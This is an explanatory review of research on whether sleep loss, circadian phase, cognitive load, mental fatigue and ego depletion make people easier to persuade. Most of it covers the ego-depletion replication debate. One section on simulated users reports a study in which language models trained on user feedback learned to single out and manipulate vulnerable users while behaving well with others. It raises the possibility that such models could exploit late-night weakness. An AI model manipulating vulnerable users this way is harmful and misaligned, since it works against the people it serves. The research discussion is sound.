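# Fatigue, late-night use and self-control: when people are easier to influence, and whether simulated users should show it

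## What the claim says: five states and two kinds of yielding

Susceptibility to influence is the likelihood that a person yields to an attempt at persuasion, or keeps using a product against their own intention. It differs between people, and it is commonly thought to vary within one person too, so that someone gives in more easily and finds it harder to stop when they are tired, up late, distracted or worn out by earlier self-control (overriding an impulse or habit in favour of a goal). Psychologists and sleep researchers have tested parts of this view, mostly separately. The answer also matters to developers of AI systems, because they train and test some of those systems on simulated users, whose self-control may or may not vary with the time of day.

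Suppose a woman is half watching television at 1 a.m. with her phone in her hand. She slept five and a half hours last night, got up at seven, spent the day on a client's accounts, and has just kept her temper through a ten-minute call with her brother. An app offers her a free month of its paid version. She accepts, then scrolls for another forty minutes, though she had meant to be asleep by midnight.

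### Five states

She would probably blame it all on being tired. That word covers several conditions with different causes, and specialists in aviation medicine, who have to work out why tired pilots make mistakes, distinguish some of them. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2021) attributes sleepiness mainly to lost sleep, long hours awake and a disturbed body clock, and mental fatigue mainly to long or demanding work. Experiments on attention and self-control suggest two more possible conditions, cognitive load and ego depletion.

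| State | Cause | Time scale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Too little sleep, from a shortened night (restriction) to a whole night awake (total deprivation) | Hours to weeks; short nights add up | Sleep |
| Circadian phase | Where a person is in the body's daily cycle of alertness, as distinct from the time on the clock | A main low once a day, usually between 2 and 6 a.m. | Waiting until the cycle turns |
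| Mental fatigue | Long mental work | Usually half an hour of work or more | Rest; a new incentive can also restore performance |
| Cognitive load | Something else that demands attention and working memory at the same moment | As long as the other demand lasts | Dropping the other demand |
| Ego depletion (a hypothesis) | Self-control exerted on an earlier task | Often 3 to 10 minutes of effort, with a cost on the next task | In theory, rest |

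Sleep loss and circadian phase are hard to separate because a late night brings both. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, reviews the account that sleep researchers have used for four decades. Pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The account also includes a clock with a period of about a day, which, according to *Hemispheric efficiency during the day*, reaches its highest level in the early evening and its lowest in the early morning. By 1 a.m. the woman has been building up sleep pressure for eighteen hours, but the phase of her clock is less certain. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues note that the nightly low arrives at different times for different people, and that falling asleep is especially hard in the couple of hours before a person's usual bedtime. Someone who normally goes to bed at two may still be in that wakeful period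 at one.

When volunteers stay up all night, their time awake and circadian phase advance together, so the experiment can't show which process impaired them. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* points to forced desynchrony as the way to separate the two. This protocol gradually shifts sleep and waking across the body's circadian cycle, so that a person is sometimes freshly rested at the cycle's low point and sometimes long awake at its peak.

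The television adds cognitive load, which is a demand on the mind in the moment. Load can lead to mental fatigue, which *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* describes as the result of long periods of mental overload. If the woman switches the television off, the load ends but her fatigue from the accounts remains. Load can also push behaviour in either direction. *Taming the white bear* (Wallaert, Ward and Mann, 2023) summarises experiments in which people whose minds were partly occupied ate more when food cues stood out and less when reminders of a diet stood out, with a similar pattern for smoking. The paper explains this by proposing that people under load attend to whatever is most prominent and neglect the rest. For the woman on the sofa, the most prominent thing is probably the app.

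Mental fatigue and ego depletion have similar descriptions, but in the laboratory they usually differ in duration. Ego depletion is the hypothesis that exerting self-control on one task (holding one's temper on the phone) worsens self-control on the next. *The Strength Model of Self-Control in Sport and Exercise Psychology* contrasts a 90-minute task in a study of mental fatigue with a depletion study that used five minutes of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. In several depletion experiments, participants did not report feeling more fatigued afterwards. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* reports that in studies of long continuous work, the ability to hold back a response rarely declined before 40 minutes. After two hours of such work, an unexpected cash reward brought one group's performance back to its early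 level. If five minutes of effort does harm self-control, ordinary fatigue is an unlikely reason. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, suggest a shift in motivation, or people's beliefs about their own mental resources. Researchers have disputed for years whether the short-task effect exists at all.

The two do overlap with longer tasks. Mangin and colleagues had 83 people do a Stroop task for half an hour in one session and watch a nature documentary for the same time in another. After each, participants squeezed a handgrip until they could not go on. They gave up about 8% sooner after the Stroop task. Those whose performance slipped most during the half hour also tended to lose most on the handgrip, but the correlation was only 0.27. After controlling for boredom, it fell to 0.22 and was no longer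 statistically significant. This link is too weak to use one state as a proxy for the other.

### Two kinds of yielding

The woman yielded in two different ways. First, she was persuaded to accept the free month. Persuasion can mean a changed attitude, a changed belief or mere compliance, so she may have said yes without thinking any better of the product. Second, she kept scrolling for forty minutes without anyone persuading her to. This was a failure to stop only because she had planned to be asleep by midnight.

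The two kinds of yielding may not come from one weakened faculty, so an experiment on one may not tell us about the other. Results do not carry over reliably even from one form of persuasion to another. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. The conversations changed opinions and led more people to sign, raising signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second experiment. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Of the eight strategies, packing the conversation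 with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

Some findings do hold across outcomes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to donations of real money. But the researchers could only learn this by measuring donations as well as attitudes. Scrolling is even less like attitude change than donating is, since it may involve no message at all. The same state could even have opposite effects on persuasion and scrolling. Heavy sleepiness might lead the woman to accept a poor argument, then end her scrolling ten minutes later by putting her to sleep. So a study showing that tired people are easier to persuade doesn't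 establish that they find it harder to put the phone down, or vice versa.

### States, traits and the size of an effect

All five conditions in the table are temporary. Traits, such as general impulsiveness or chronotype (a person's stable tendency to be most alert early or late in the day), are lasting. The two are easy to confuse in data. If an app's records show that users accept offers more often at 1 a.m. than at 1 p.m., the late hour may weaken people's resistance, or the people awake at 1 a.m. may differ from the rest and would accept just as readily at 1 p.m.

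Comparisons between people can mislead even about the direction of an effect within one person. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, retells an example about typists. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster, so advising a typist to speed up would increase errors.

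Two designs avoid this problem. Researchers can assign people to a state at random, for instance by drawing lots for who stays up, so that traits even out between the groups. Or they can compare the same person in two states, which holds traits fixed. But if people in the second design choose their own late nights, whatever kept them up (a quarrel, a deadline) may also be what made them yield. Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond (2025), in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*, therefore set the sleep themselves. They asked 118 young adults from a US university to aim for 5 to 6 hours a night for one week and 8 to 9 hours for another, in random order, with a free week between. The random order mattered because, on one test of self-restraint, participants wrongly pressed a key about 6 percentage points more often the second time they took it, regardless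 of which sleep week came second. If everyone had done the short-sleep week last, this increase would have looked like an effect of short sleep.

Short sleep made these participants sleepier, but it did not measurably change their restraint or their delay discounting, the tendency to take a small reward now over a larger one later. In a second experiment, 119 people took the same tests at 4 p.m. and at 4 a.m., and they favoured the immediate reward more at 4 a.m. This looks like an effect of circadian phase rather than of sleep loss, but anyone taking a test at 4 a.m. has also either stayed up or cut short a night's sleep.

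Researchers compare results like these across studies using the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. In an experiment reported by Wallaert and colleagues, experimenters gave students candy, told some of them not to eat it and gave the others no instruction. The students rated how restricted they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. The forbidden group averaged 6.81 and the others 5.80. The standard deviation was about 2.2, so the 1.01-point difference gives a d of 0.45. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the forbidden group would report feeling more restricted than one from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in delay discounting between the short-sleep and full-sleep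 weeks had a d of 0.04.

Studies that test the same people twice sometimes divide by the spread of individual changes instead, which can make the effect look bigger. The handgrip loss that Mangin and colleagues measured is 0.36 by that method and about 0.17 by the ordinary one. Both figures are averages, and *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect* points out that an average effect describes each individual only if the effect is identical for everyone, which is rarely a realistic assumption.

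### Simulated users and well-timed messages

A user simulator is a program that stands in for human users when developers train or test an AI system. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define it as a function that takes the task, the system, information about the user and the interaction history, and returns the user's next action. Their examples of individual characteristics are age, technical proficiency, preferences and cognitive style, which are closer to traits than to states. The most common kind of simulator today is a language model instructed to play a user. How closely a simulator resembles real users affects the assistant trained with it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulators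 and had 283 people judge the results. People preferred the assistant trained against a role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages.

An AI system can learn when to act from the rewards it receives. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses its next action, and training shifts that rule towards whatever earns reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from LinkedIn, where an older rule sent a message only if it would raise the chance of a visit by a large enough proportion. Suppose a message would raise that chance from 40% to 50% at seven in the evening, a gain of a quarter, and from 10% to 20% at one in the morning, a doubling. A rule that requires a gain of at least half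 would delay the message until one. Yuan and colleagues replaced the older rule with a learned policy, which decides at regular intervals whether to send or wait and receives a reward each time the user visits.

Such a system doesn't need to represent tiredness. If people respond more readily at certain hours, for whatever reason, a policy that can observe the hour, or some trace of it in recent activity, can get more responses by favouring those hours. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later LinkedIn system, does use the term "user fatigue", but it means weariness of notifications, and the policy is penalised for sending too many.

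Rewarding a model for user approval carries a similar risk. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. It is a small inference from vulnerable users to vulnerable hours, which a model could learn to identify in the same way. If simulated users resist as well at 1 a.m. as at 1 p.m., the model has no late-night weakness to exploit during training, and testers can't find out whether it would exploit one.

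## Ego depletion and its replication record

Ego depletion is the only one of the five states whose existence psychologists dispute. In the 1990s, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his students proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply of something like energy, which each use runs down. Baumeister's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* traces the idea to older research in which people's control over their attention got worse the longer they used it, even among navy personnel watching sonar screens for enemy submarines.

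### Radishes, chocolates and impossible puzzles

Most experiments on the hypothesis use the sequential-task paradigm, in which researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group does a task that requires self-control, while the other does a similar task that requires little. Both groups then do the same second task, which also requires self-control but is usually otherwise unrelated to the first. If the first group does worse on the second task, the difference is the depletion effect. Researchers change the task because people who keep doing the same one, such as naming ink colours, may do worse simply because they are bored with it. Doing worse on an unrelated task suggests that both tasks draw on a common supply.

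The best-known example is in *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998), by Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice. They brought 67 hungry students, one at a time, into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some had to eat radishes without touching the chocolates and cookies on the table. Others could eat the sweets, and a third group got no food. About five minutes later, the students tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, which was impossible. The researchers timed how long each student kept trying. On average, the radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate group after about 19 and the group without food after about 21.

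In another experiment in the same paper, students who had suppressed their emotions during a film later solved fewer anagrams. The paper also introduced a task that later replications borrowed. Participants first cross out every letter "e" in a text until this becomes a habit. The depletion group then gets complicated rules about which e's to skip, so they must keep overriding the habit.

### A medium effect, or none

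By 2010, enough experiments had been published for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found a medium-to-large effect (d = 0.62). Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his own laboratory had struggled to reproduce the effect. He and Nikos Chatzisarantis turned to the meta-analysis because so many other laboratories had reported success.

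After failing to produce the effect themselves, Carter and McCullough (2014) re-examined the 198 tests in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*. They counted 151 statistically significant results, but about 109 to 125 would have been expected given the sizes of the studies and of the effect. The surplus suggests that many null results went unpublished, or that researchers turned some of them into positive ones, for instance by measuring several outcomes and reporting only those that showed the effect.

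According to *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, the 198 tests had 10,782 participants in total, or about 54 each. With 54 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach a d of roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, most published studies of this size will have found a large effect even if the true effect is tiny, which can inflate the average.

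Carter and McCullough corrected for this by fitting a line that predicts each study's effect from its standard error, a measure of chance error that shrinks as samples grow. Their line was d = −0.10 + 2.72 × standard error. It predicts a d of about 0.66 for a study of 54 people, which has a standard error of roughly 0.28, and about 0.14 for a study of 500. For a study with no chance error, it predicts −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.02, so by this method the depletion effect was indistinguishable from zero.

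But the answer depends heavily on the method. Simulations show that this line overcorrects when a real effect exists. An older technique, which filled in 73 studies that seemed to be missing, gave a d of about 0.5, though it tends to correct too little. A variant of the line that uses the square of the standard error gave 0.25, but Carter and McCullough followed a convention that allows the variant only if the first line finds an effect, and it had not. This two-step procedure, which they preferred, has done well in at least one check against fuller data. US regulators hold the results of 74 antidepressant trials, both published and unpublished, which show an average effect of 0.31. The published trials alone show 0.41, and the procedure reduced that to 0.29.

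In *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”* (2014), Hagger and Chatzisarantis reproduced the corrected result but argued that it was too soon to dismiss the effect. A year later, Carter, McCullough and others published a new meta-analysis that added unpublished studies and used stricter inclusion rules. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* criticises them for discarding most of the published literature and relying on unpublished work from a small group of investigators, and notes that their broadest average effect was still 0.43 before correction. No correction formula could settle the dispute, because nobody knew how many null results had gone unpublished or why.

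### Four multi-lab studies

Psychologists therefore turned to preregistered studies run by many laboratories. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and a method of analysis in advance. When many laboratories run the same procedure and pool all their data, null results can't be left out.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) was the first of these on ego depletion, with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. It took its procedure from a 2014 experiment by Chandra Sripada and colleagues that had found a d of 0.69. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks. Participants pressed a button whenever a word on a screen contained an "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near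 another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the odd one out, which is harder when the digit doesn't match its position, as with the 2 in 112, than when it does, as in 121. The depletion group did hardly any worse on this second task (d = 0.04), although 22 of the 23 teams had predicted an effect. Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, reports that two laboratories found a significant effect and a third found one in the opposite direction.

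*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) reports a second collaboration, which used different tasks. In 12 laboratories, 1,775 people did a Stroop task or an easier equivalent, followed by an antisaccade task, in which something flashes on one side of a screen and the participant has to override the reflex to look at it and look at the other side instead. The depletion effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.10. It rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have been responding at random. The higher figure is harder to interpret, because giving up and pressing keys at random could itself be a result of depletion.

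Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran the largest of the four studies, with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion proposed tasks that they considered typical of the field, the participating laboratories rated them, and each laboratory then used one of two procedures:

- In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page for 7 minutes, then worked on a second page for 8 minutes, either by the same rule or by a harder one. Afterwards they tried to trace figures, two of the three impossible, for as long as they liked up to 20 minutes.
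- In the other 16, participants wrote about a recent trip for 5 minutes, and those in the depletion group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". They then estimated such things as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The overall effect was 0.06, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.12 on the puzzles and 0.01 on the estimates. The depletion group gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner than the others, out of roughly 17 minutes. In the radish experiment, which used similar puzzles, the gap was more than ten minutes.

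Vohs and colleagues also compared the hypothesis of no effect with that of an effect of around 0.30, about halfway between the estimates from the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect. This is evidence against an effect near 0.30, but much weaker evidence against one near 0.08, the estimate when the researchers analysed all participants. That estimate was statistically significant, though the analysis was exploratory. Their preregistered rules had excluded 30% of the sample, often for making too many errors on the letter task, not being native speakers or using a phone.

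Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, proposed that the first tasks in earlier studies had been too mild. Their participants did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes and then a Go/No-Go task, in which people press a key as fast as they can for most items but must hold back for a few. The frequent presses build a habit, and the errors show how often a person fails to stop it. Across 14 laboratory and online samples totalling 2,078 people, the depletion effect was between 0.31 and 0.35. The results varied no more between samples than chance would produce, and the data were over 700 times more likely if an effect existed than if it did not.

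| Study | First task | Second task | Sample | Depletion effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Letter-"e" task on a computer, about as long as in many earlier experiments | Odd digit out | 23 labs, 2,141 people | 0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Stroop task | Antisaccade task | 12 labs, 1,775 people | 0.10; 0.16 after exclusions |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Letter-"e" task on paper (15 minutes, the last 8 under harder rules) or restricted writing (5 minutes) | Impossible puzzles or estimates | 36 labs, 3,531 people | 0.06 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.14); 0.08 without exclusions |
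| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Antisaccade task (30 to 40 minutes) | Go/No-Go task | 14 samples, 2,078 people | 0.31 to 0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means a randomly chosen person from the depletion group would do worse than one from the control group about 59% of the time. For the first three studies, the figure is between 51% and 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, an experiment needs about 3,100 participants, nearly sixty times as many as the average test in the 2010 meta-analysis. If the true effect of a short task is around 0.10, luck or selective reporting played a large part in most of the early successes.

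### Did the first tasks deplete anyone?

Baumeister argues that most of the researchers who failed to find the effect had not created the depleted state, and so never tested the theory. He and Kathleen Vohs first made this case against the 2016 study in their reply, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. Baumeister had suggested several well-tried procedures, but the organisers wanted computerised tasks that did not depend on language or culture. He then passed along to them Sripada's procedure, which he did not know well. It left out the stage in which participants form a habit by crossing out every "e", so in Baumeister and Vohs's view they had no habit to override.

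Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), replying to *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, argued that time pressure creates an urge of its own. A participant who spots an "e" wants to press the button at once and has to stop to apply the rule. They added that earlier experiments had found depletion with similar tasks of similar length. Sripada and colleagues pointed to other differences. Their own participants were paid community volunteers in a drug trial who had waited an hour after swallowing a capsule, and they may have been more motivated than students earning course credit.

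Participants' ratings of the first task, known as manipulation checks, can help test the defence by showing whether the task produced the intended state. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pooled the ratings of 2,058 participants in the 2016 study. The depletion group found the letter task more effortful, difficult and frustrating than the control group did, but hardly more tiring (d = 0.07, not significant). Even in the depletion group, only effort, of the four ratings, averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Baumeister and Vohs therefore had a point if depletion is supposed to feel like fatigue, because the 2016 task produced very little fatigue.

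Dang then looked for depletion among the people who had found the task hard. In the depletion group, those who reported more effort responded more slowly and less consistently on the digit task. The control group showed no such relationship. This does not firmly support Baumeister's view that the replication more or less worked, because people were randomly assigned to the harder letter task but not to finding it effortful. Some may have struggled with both tasks for the same reason, such as poor concentration that day. The control group might not have shown this link because its first task was easy for almost everyone.

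Drummond and Philipp (2017), in another commentary on the dispute, argued that an analysis should follow the chain the theory proposes, in which the harder task causes depletion and depletion worsens performance. They estimated how much of the harder task's effect passed through each rating. The path through fatigue, which Baumeister and Vohs had named as the best sign of depletion, was statistically significant but tiny, with coefficients of about 0.002. The paths through difficulty and frustration were larger, at 0.02 to 0.04, but still small. This doesn't refute the defence either, because a task that barely tires people can have almost no effect through fatigue, however harmful fatigue may be.

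The study by Vohs and colleagues is a better test, because its letter task did include the habit-forming stage and specialists had helped choose the procedures. The manipulation worked, at least for effort. On a scale from 1 to 7, the depletion group rated the first task 4.5 for effort and difficulty and the control group 2.6, a very large difference. Frustration also rose sharply, but fatigue rose only from 2.9 to 3.3 (d = 0.24). Although the participants had clearly worked hard, their later performance hardly suffered.

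Writing without "a" or "n" raised effort ratings far more than the letter task did (d = 3.09 against 0.46), but it had no visible effect on the task that followed. If effort depletes self-control, the writing task should have had the larger effect, so comparing the two procedures further weakens the defence.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, reply that estimating watermelon seeds doesn't measure self-control. Clinicians use the test to help identify conditions such as dementia, and its scoring rewards typical answers rather than accurate ones. Englert and Bertrams suspect that 15 minutes of crossing out letters bored the control group, and that coping with boredom takes self-control too. They also doubt that persisting with an impossible puzzle is good performance, since a person who realises it is impossible does better to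 stop. These criticisms are reasonable, but they also weaken the older evidence for depletion. The radish experiment measured persistence at impossible puzzles, and Vohs and colleagues chose both outcome tasks because earlier depletion research had used them.

Vohs and colleagues did find some support for the defence, as the depletion effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their ratings after the second task. Someone who had just given up on a puzzle might well remember the first task as more tiring than it had seemed at the time.

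Baumeister counts this study as a partial success because one analysis was significant and the other was not. The difference matters less than he suggests, since the two estimates were 0.08 and 0.06. He also argues more broadly that true failures are rare because most failed studies never created depletion. Testing that argument requires a measure of depletion other than the drop in performance it is supposed to explain, or no failure could count against the theory. One possible measure is effort ratings, by which Vohs and colleagues did create depletion but found almost no effect on performance. Another is fatigue ratings, by which the first tasks in both their study and the 2016 study were weak.

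### Longer exertion and the 2025 result

In line with the second reading, the 2025 study made the first task long enough to be tiring. Its critics have mostly accepted the result but objected to calling it ego depletion. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in both the 2016 study and the one led by Vohs, argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that brief, weak tasks had failed to produce consistent results, while research on hours of work reliably finds consequences. In his view, Dang and colleagues got the result of a fatigue experiment because they made their first task resemble one.

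Baumeister's account is close to this. He calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue" and blames the earlier failures on organisers who wanted quick procedures. He and Inzlicht cite some of the same evidence from hospitals, where doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day and staff clean their hands less often towards the end of a shift. Baumeister treats these findings as depletion, while Inzlicht treats them as fatigue. They disagree partly over whether self-control depends on a resource of its own, which cannot be determined from the size of the 2025 effect.

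Whether the length of the first task made the difference matters more for predicting behaviour. The four studies can't establish this, because no two used the same pair of tasks. Dang and colleagues moved the antisaccade task from second in 2021 to first in 2025, made it long and demanding, and measured the outcome with a new task. Any of these changes might have increased the effect. Other evidence on length is mixed. Hagger and Chatzisarantis report that the effect varied with the length of the first task in their 2010 meta-analysis, but that analysis included the same possibly biased studies as the headline figure. An experiment by Wanja Wolff, Englert and others, *Task duration and task order do not matter* (2021), found no effect of duration on later self-control. A convincing test would randomly assign people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task and then measure everyone's self-control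 in the same way.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2025 procedure yet, but a preregistered result that holds across 14 samples is much stronger evidence than the small experiments the theory was first based on. The result is also fairly consistent with the handgrip study by Mangin and colleagues, in which the first task lasted half an hour.

On present evidence, exerting self-control for a few minutes has little or no effect on self-control in the next few minutes. The true effect may not be exactly zero, but the confidence intervals of the 2016 study and of Vohs and colleagues' study both end at about 0.15, far below the 2010 meta-analysis's estimate of 0.62. The evidence for an effect after half an hour or more of demanding work is good, but it comes mainly from laboratory tests of holding back a response. The ten minutes that the woman on the sofa spent keeping her temper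 with her brother are therefore a poor explanation for anything she did at 1 a.m. Her day of work on a client's accounts is a better explanation, but laboratory tests such as the Go/No-Go task don't include a persuasive message or a product that she enjoys using.

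## Fatigue: less able or less willing

After half an hour or more of demanding work, people get worse at holding back a response. They may have become less able to control themselves, or less willing to make the effort. The two look alike from outside until people have a good enough reason to try, which should improve their performance only if they were unwilling. The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence or protect a tired person.

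### Why control might decline

In Baumeister's original theory, self-control used up a kind of fuel. Inzlicht and Schmeichel, in *Beyond limited resources*, compare this to a phone battery. A phone with a flat battery can't make even an urgent call, so a person who had run out of self-control should fail whatever the reward. But in experiments from 2003, people who had already exerted themselves did as well as fresh participants once they had an incentive such as cash.

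Baumeister therefore revised the theory. He now argues that people rarely run out of the resource behind self-control, but conserve what is left. They will use some of it for a good incentive, which leaves them more depleted. Consistent with this, people in one experiment did worse on a second task if they expected an important third one. Nobody has identified the resource, though. A 2007 paper proposed blood glucose, but a mental task raises local glucose use in the brain by no more than about 1%, and later experiments with more precise measurements found no drop in blood glucose after self-control.

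Inzlicht and Schmeichel explain depletion as a change in priorities rather than a loss of fuel. They argue that effort becomes more unpleasant the longer it lasts, so people shift from "have-to" goals, which they pursue out of duty, to "want-to" goals, which they enjoy. A student who leaves the library after four hours still has energy, but food, email and friends have come to matter more than the exam. They suggest that evolution favoured this shift because an animal that never left a task would miss better opportunities elsewhere. They also cite nearly 40 studies in which something pleasant or meaningful between two tasks removed the depletion effect. For example, smokers who had a cigarette between tasks showed no drop in self-control. The conservation theory doesn't explain why people would use their reserves on the next task after a cigarette, since smoking doesn't make that task more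 important.

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a related account based on opportunity cost. The mind can do only a few demanding things at once, and on this view the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing. Filling in the same tax return should therefore feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room.

People may also lose self-control after effort because they expect to. Job, Dweck and Walton (2010), in *Ego depletion—is it all in your head?*, found that people who did not regard willpower as limited showed no loss of self-control after a depleting task, and the result was the same when the researchers manipulated those beliefs. Vohs and colleagues tested this in 36 laboratories and found that beliefs about willpower made no difference to the depletion effect. That is a serious failure to replicate, because if only people who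 saw willpower as limited had suffered a sizeable loss, the difference should have shown up in a sample that large.

All these theories are about performance on tasks, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

| Explanation | Effect of a reward for self-control | What it would mean for someone trying to influence a tired person |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted resource | None, once the supply is gone | Almost any temptation works, and higher stakes don't help the person resist |
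| Conserved resource | Restores control now, at a greater cost later | Small requests get through, while large ones still meet resistance |
| Shift from "have to" to "want to" | Restores control, as an unrelated pleasure may also do | Enjoyable offers gain and appeals to duty lose |
| Opportunity cost | Restores control if it outweighs the alternatives | An attractive alternative within reach is a strong lure |
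| Beliefs about willpower | Matters mostly to people who think willpower is limited | Telling people they must be worn out may itself weaken them |

Laboratory experiments reward people for keeping control, whereas for the woman on the sofa the app is enjoyable and going to bed is a duty. Even so, only the exhausted-resource theory implies that she couldn't stop. The other theories imply that she would probably put the phone down if she had a flight at six.

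### Measuring effort by blood pressure

Performance alone can't show whether tired people are conserving a limited resource or are less motivated, because both explanations predict that they do worse without a reward and normally with one. But the two explanations predict different levels of effort. If tired people have less capacity, they must try harder than rested people to do equally well, so effort should be highest among tired people who expect a reward. If they are only less willing, effort should be lowest among tired people without a reward, and a reward should raise it to the level of rested people with the same reward.

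*Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested these predictions with 172 people. The researchers measured effort using systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after each heartbeat, which rises when the heart contracts more forcefully. Four decades of research link that force to how hard people are trying.

Half of the participants did three demanding seven-minute tasks. They kept separate counts of large and small squares, switched between classifying letters and numbers, and added four numbers in their heads. The tasks got harder whenever a participant did well. The other half watched nature films for 14 minutes and then did easy sums. Everyone then did a Stroop task for about six minutes, with an extra rule for the word "yellow". Half of each group could earn 2 cents for every correct answer, up to €4.

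Participants who did the demanding tasks rated them 5.84 out of 7 for demands, while the other group rated its films and easy sums 2.39. The first group also reported more mental fatigue afterwards (4.03 against 2.93, d = 0.90), and their blood pressure rose by 2.3 mmHg during the tasks, while the other group's fell slightly. Yet their earlier exertion had no detectable effect on the Stroop task.

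| Earlier tasks | Reward on the Stroop task | Rise in systolic pressure (mmHg) | Extra errors when word and colour clashed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | No | 1.45 | 12.05 |
| Easy | No | 1.65 | 12.08 |
| Demanding | Yes | 3.98 | 10.87 |
| Easy | Yes | 4.61 | 12.54 |

People tried harder when they could earn money, whether or not they had just worked hard, which matched neither theory's prediction. The extra effort did not significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because the "yellow" rule made the task too complicated for trying harder to help much. Mlynski and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have been large enough to hide subtler differences in effort.

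They conclude that the result counts against ego depletion and the theories behind it. The result is weaker evidence against the 2025 multi-lab study, in which the first task was up to twice as long. The comparison without a reward involved only 85 people, and its confidence interval extends to a d of 0.37, above the multi-lab estimate. The finding about incentives is firmer. Twenty-one minutes of hard work left people feeling tired, but they responded to the prospect of four euros about as strongly as people who had watched animals.

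### Baumeister and Inzlicht on the 2025 result

Baumeister thinks the 2025 multi-lab study should settle the case. By his count, ego depletion now has two complete and two partial successes in multi-lab studies. He invites critics to name any finding in social psychology with a better record, and says he has received one nomination in several years. He also argues that luck would have produced equal numbers of results for and against the theory, whereas hundreds of published results support it and almost none go the other way. This rules out luck alone, but not luck combined with the selective publication that Carter and McCullough suspected.

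Inzlicht thinks the new result is about as convincing as psychology gets, but denies that it vindicates the earlier work. There are apparently more than 1,000 studies of depletion, and he dismisses the vast majority because they relied on a few minutes of effort. They include studies claiming that depletion affects prejudice, decision-making and impulse buying. Researchers would have to test each claim again, with a long first task and about 320 participants. He is right about this, because an effect found after 40 minutes of work is no evidence that five minutes would produce one.

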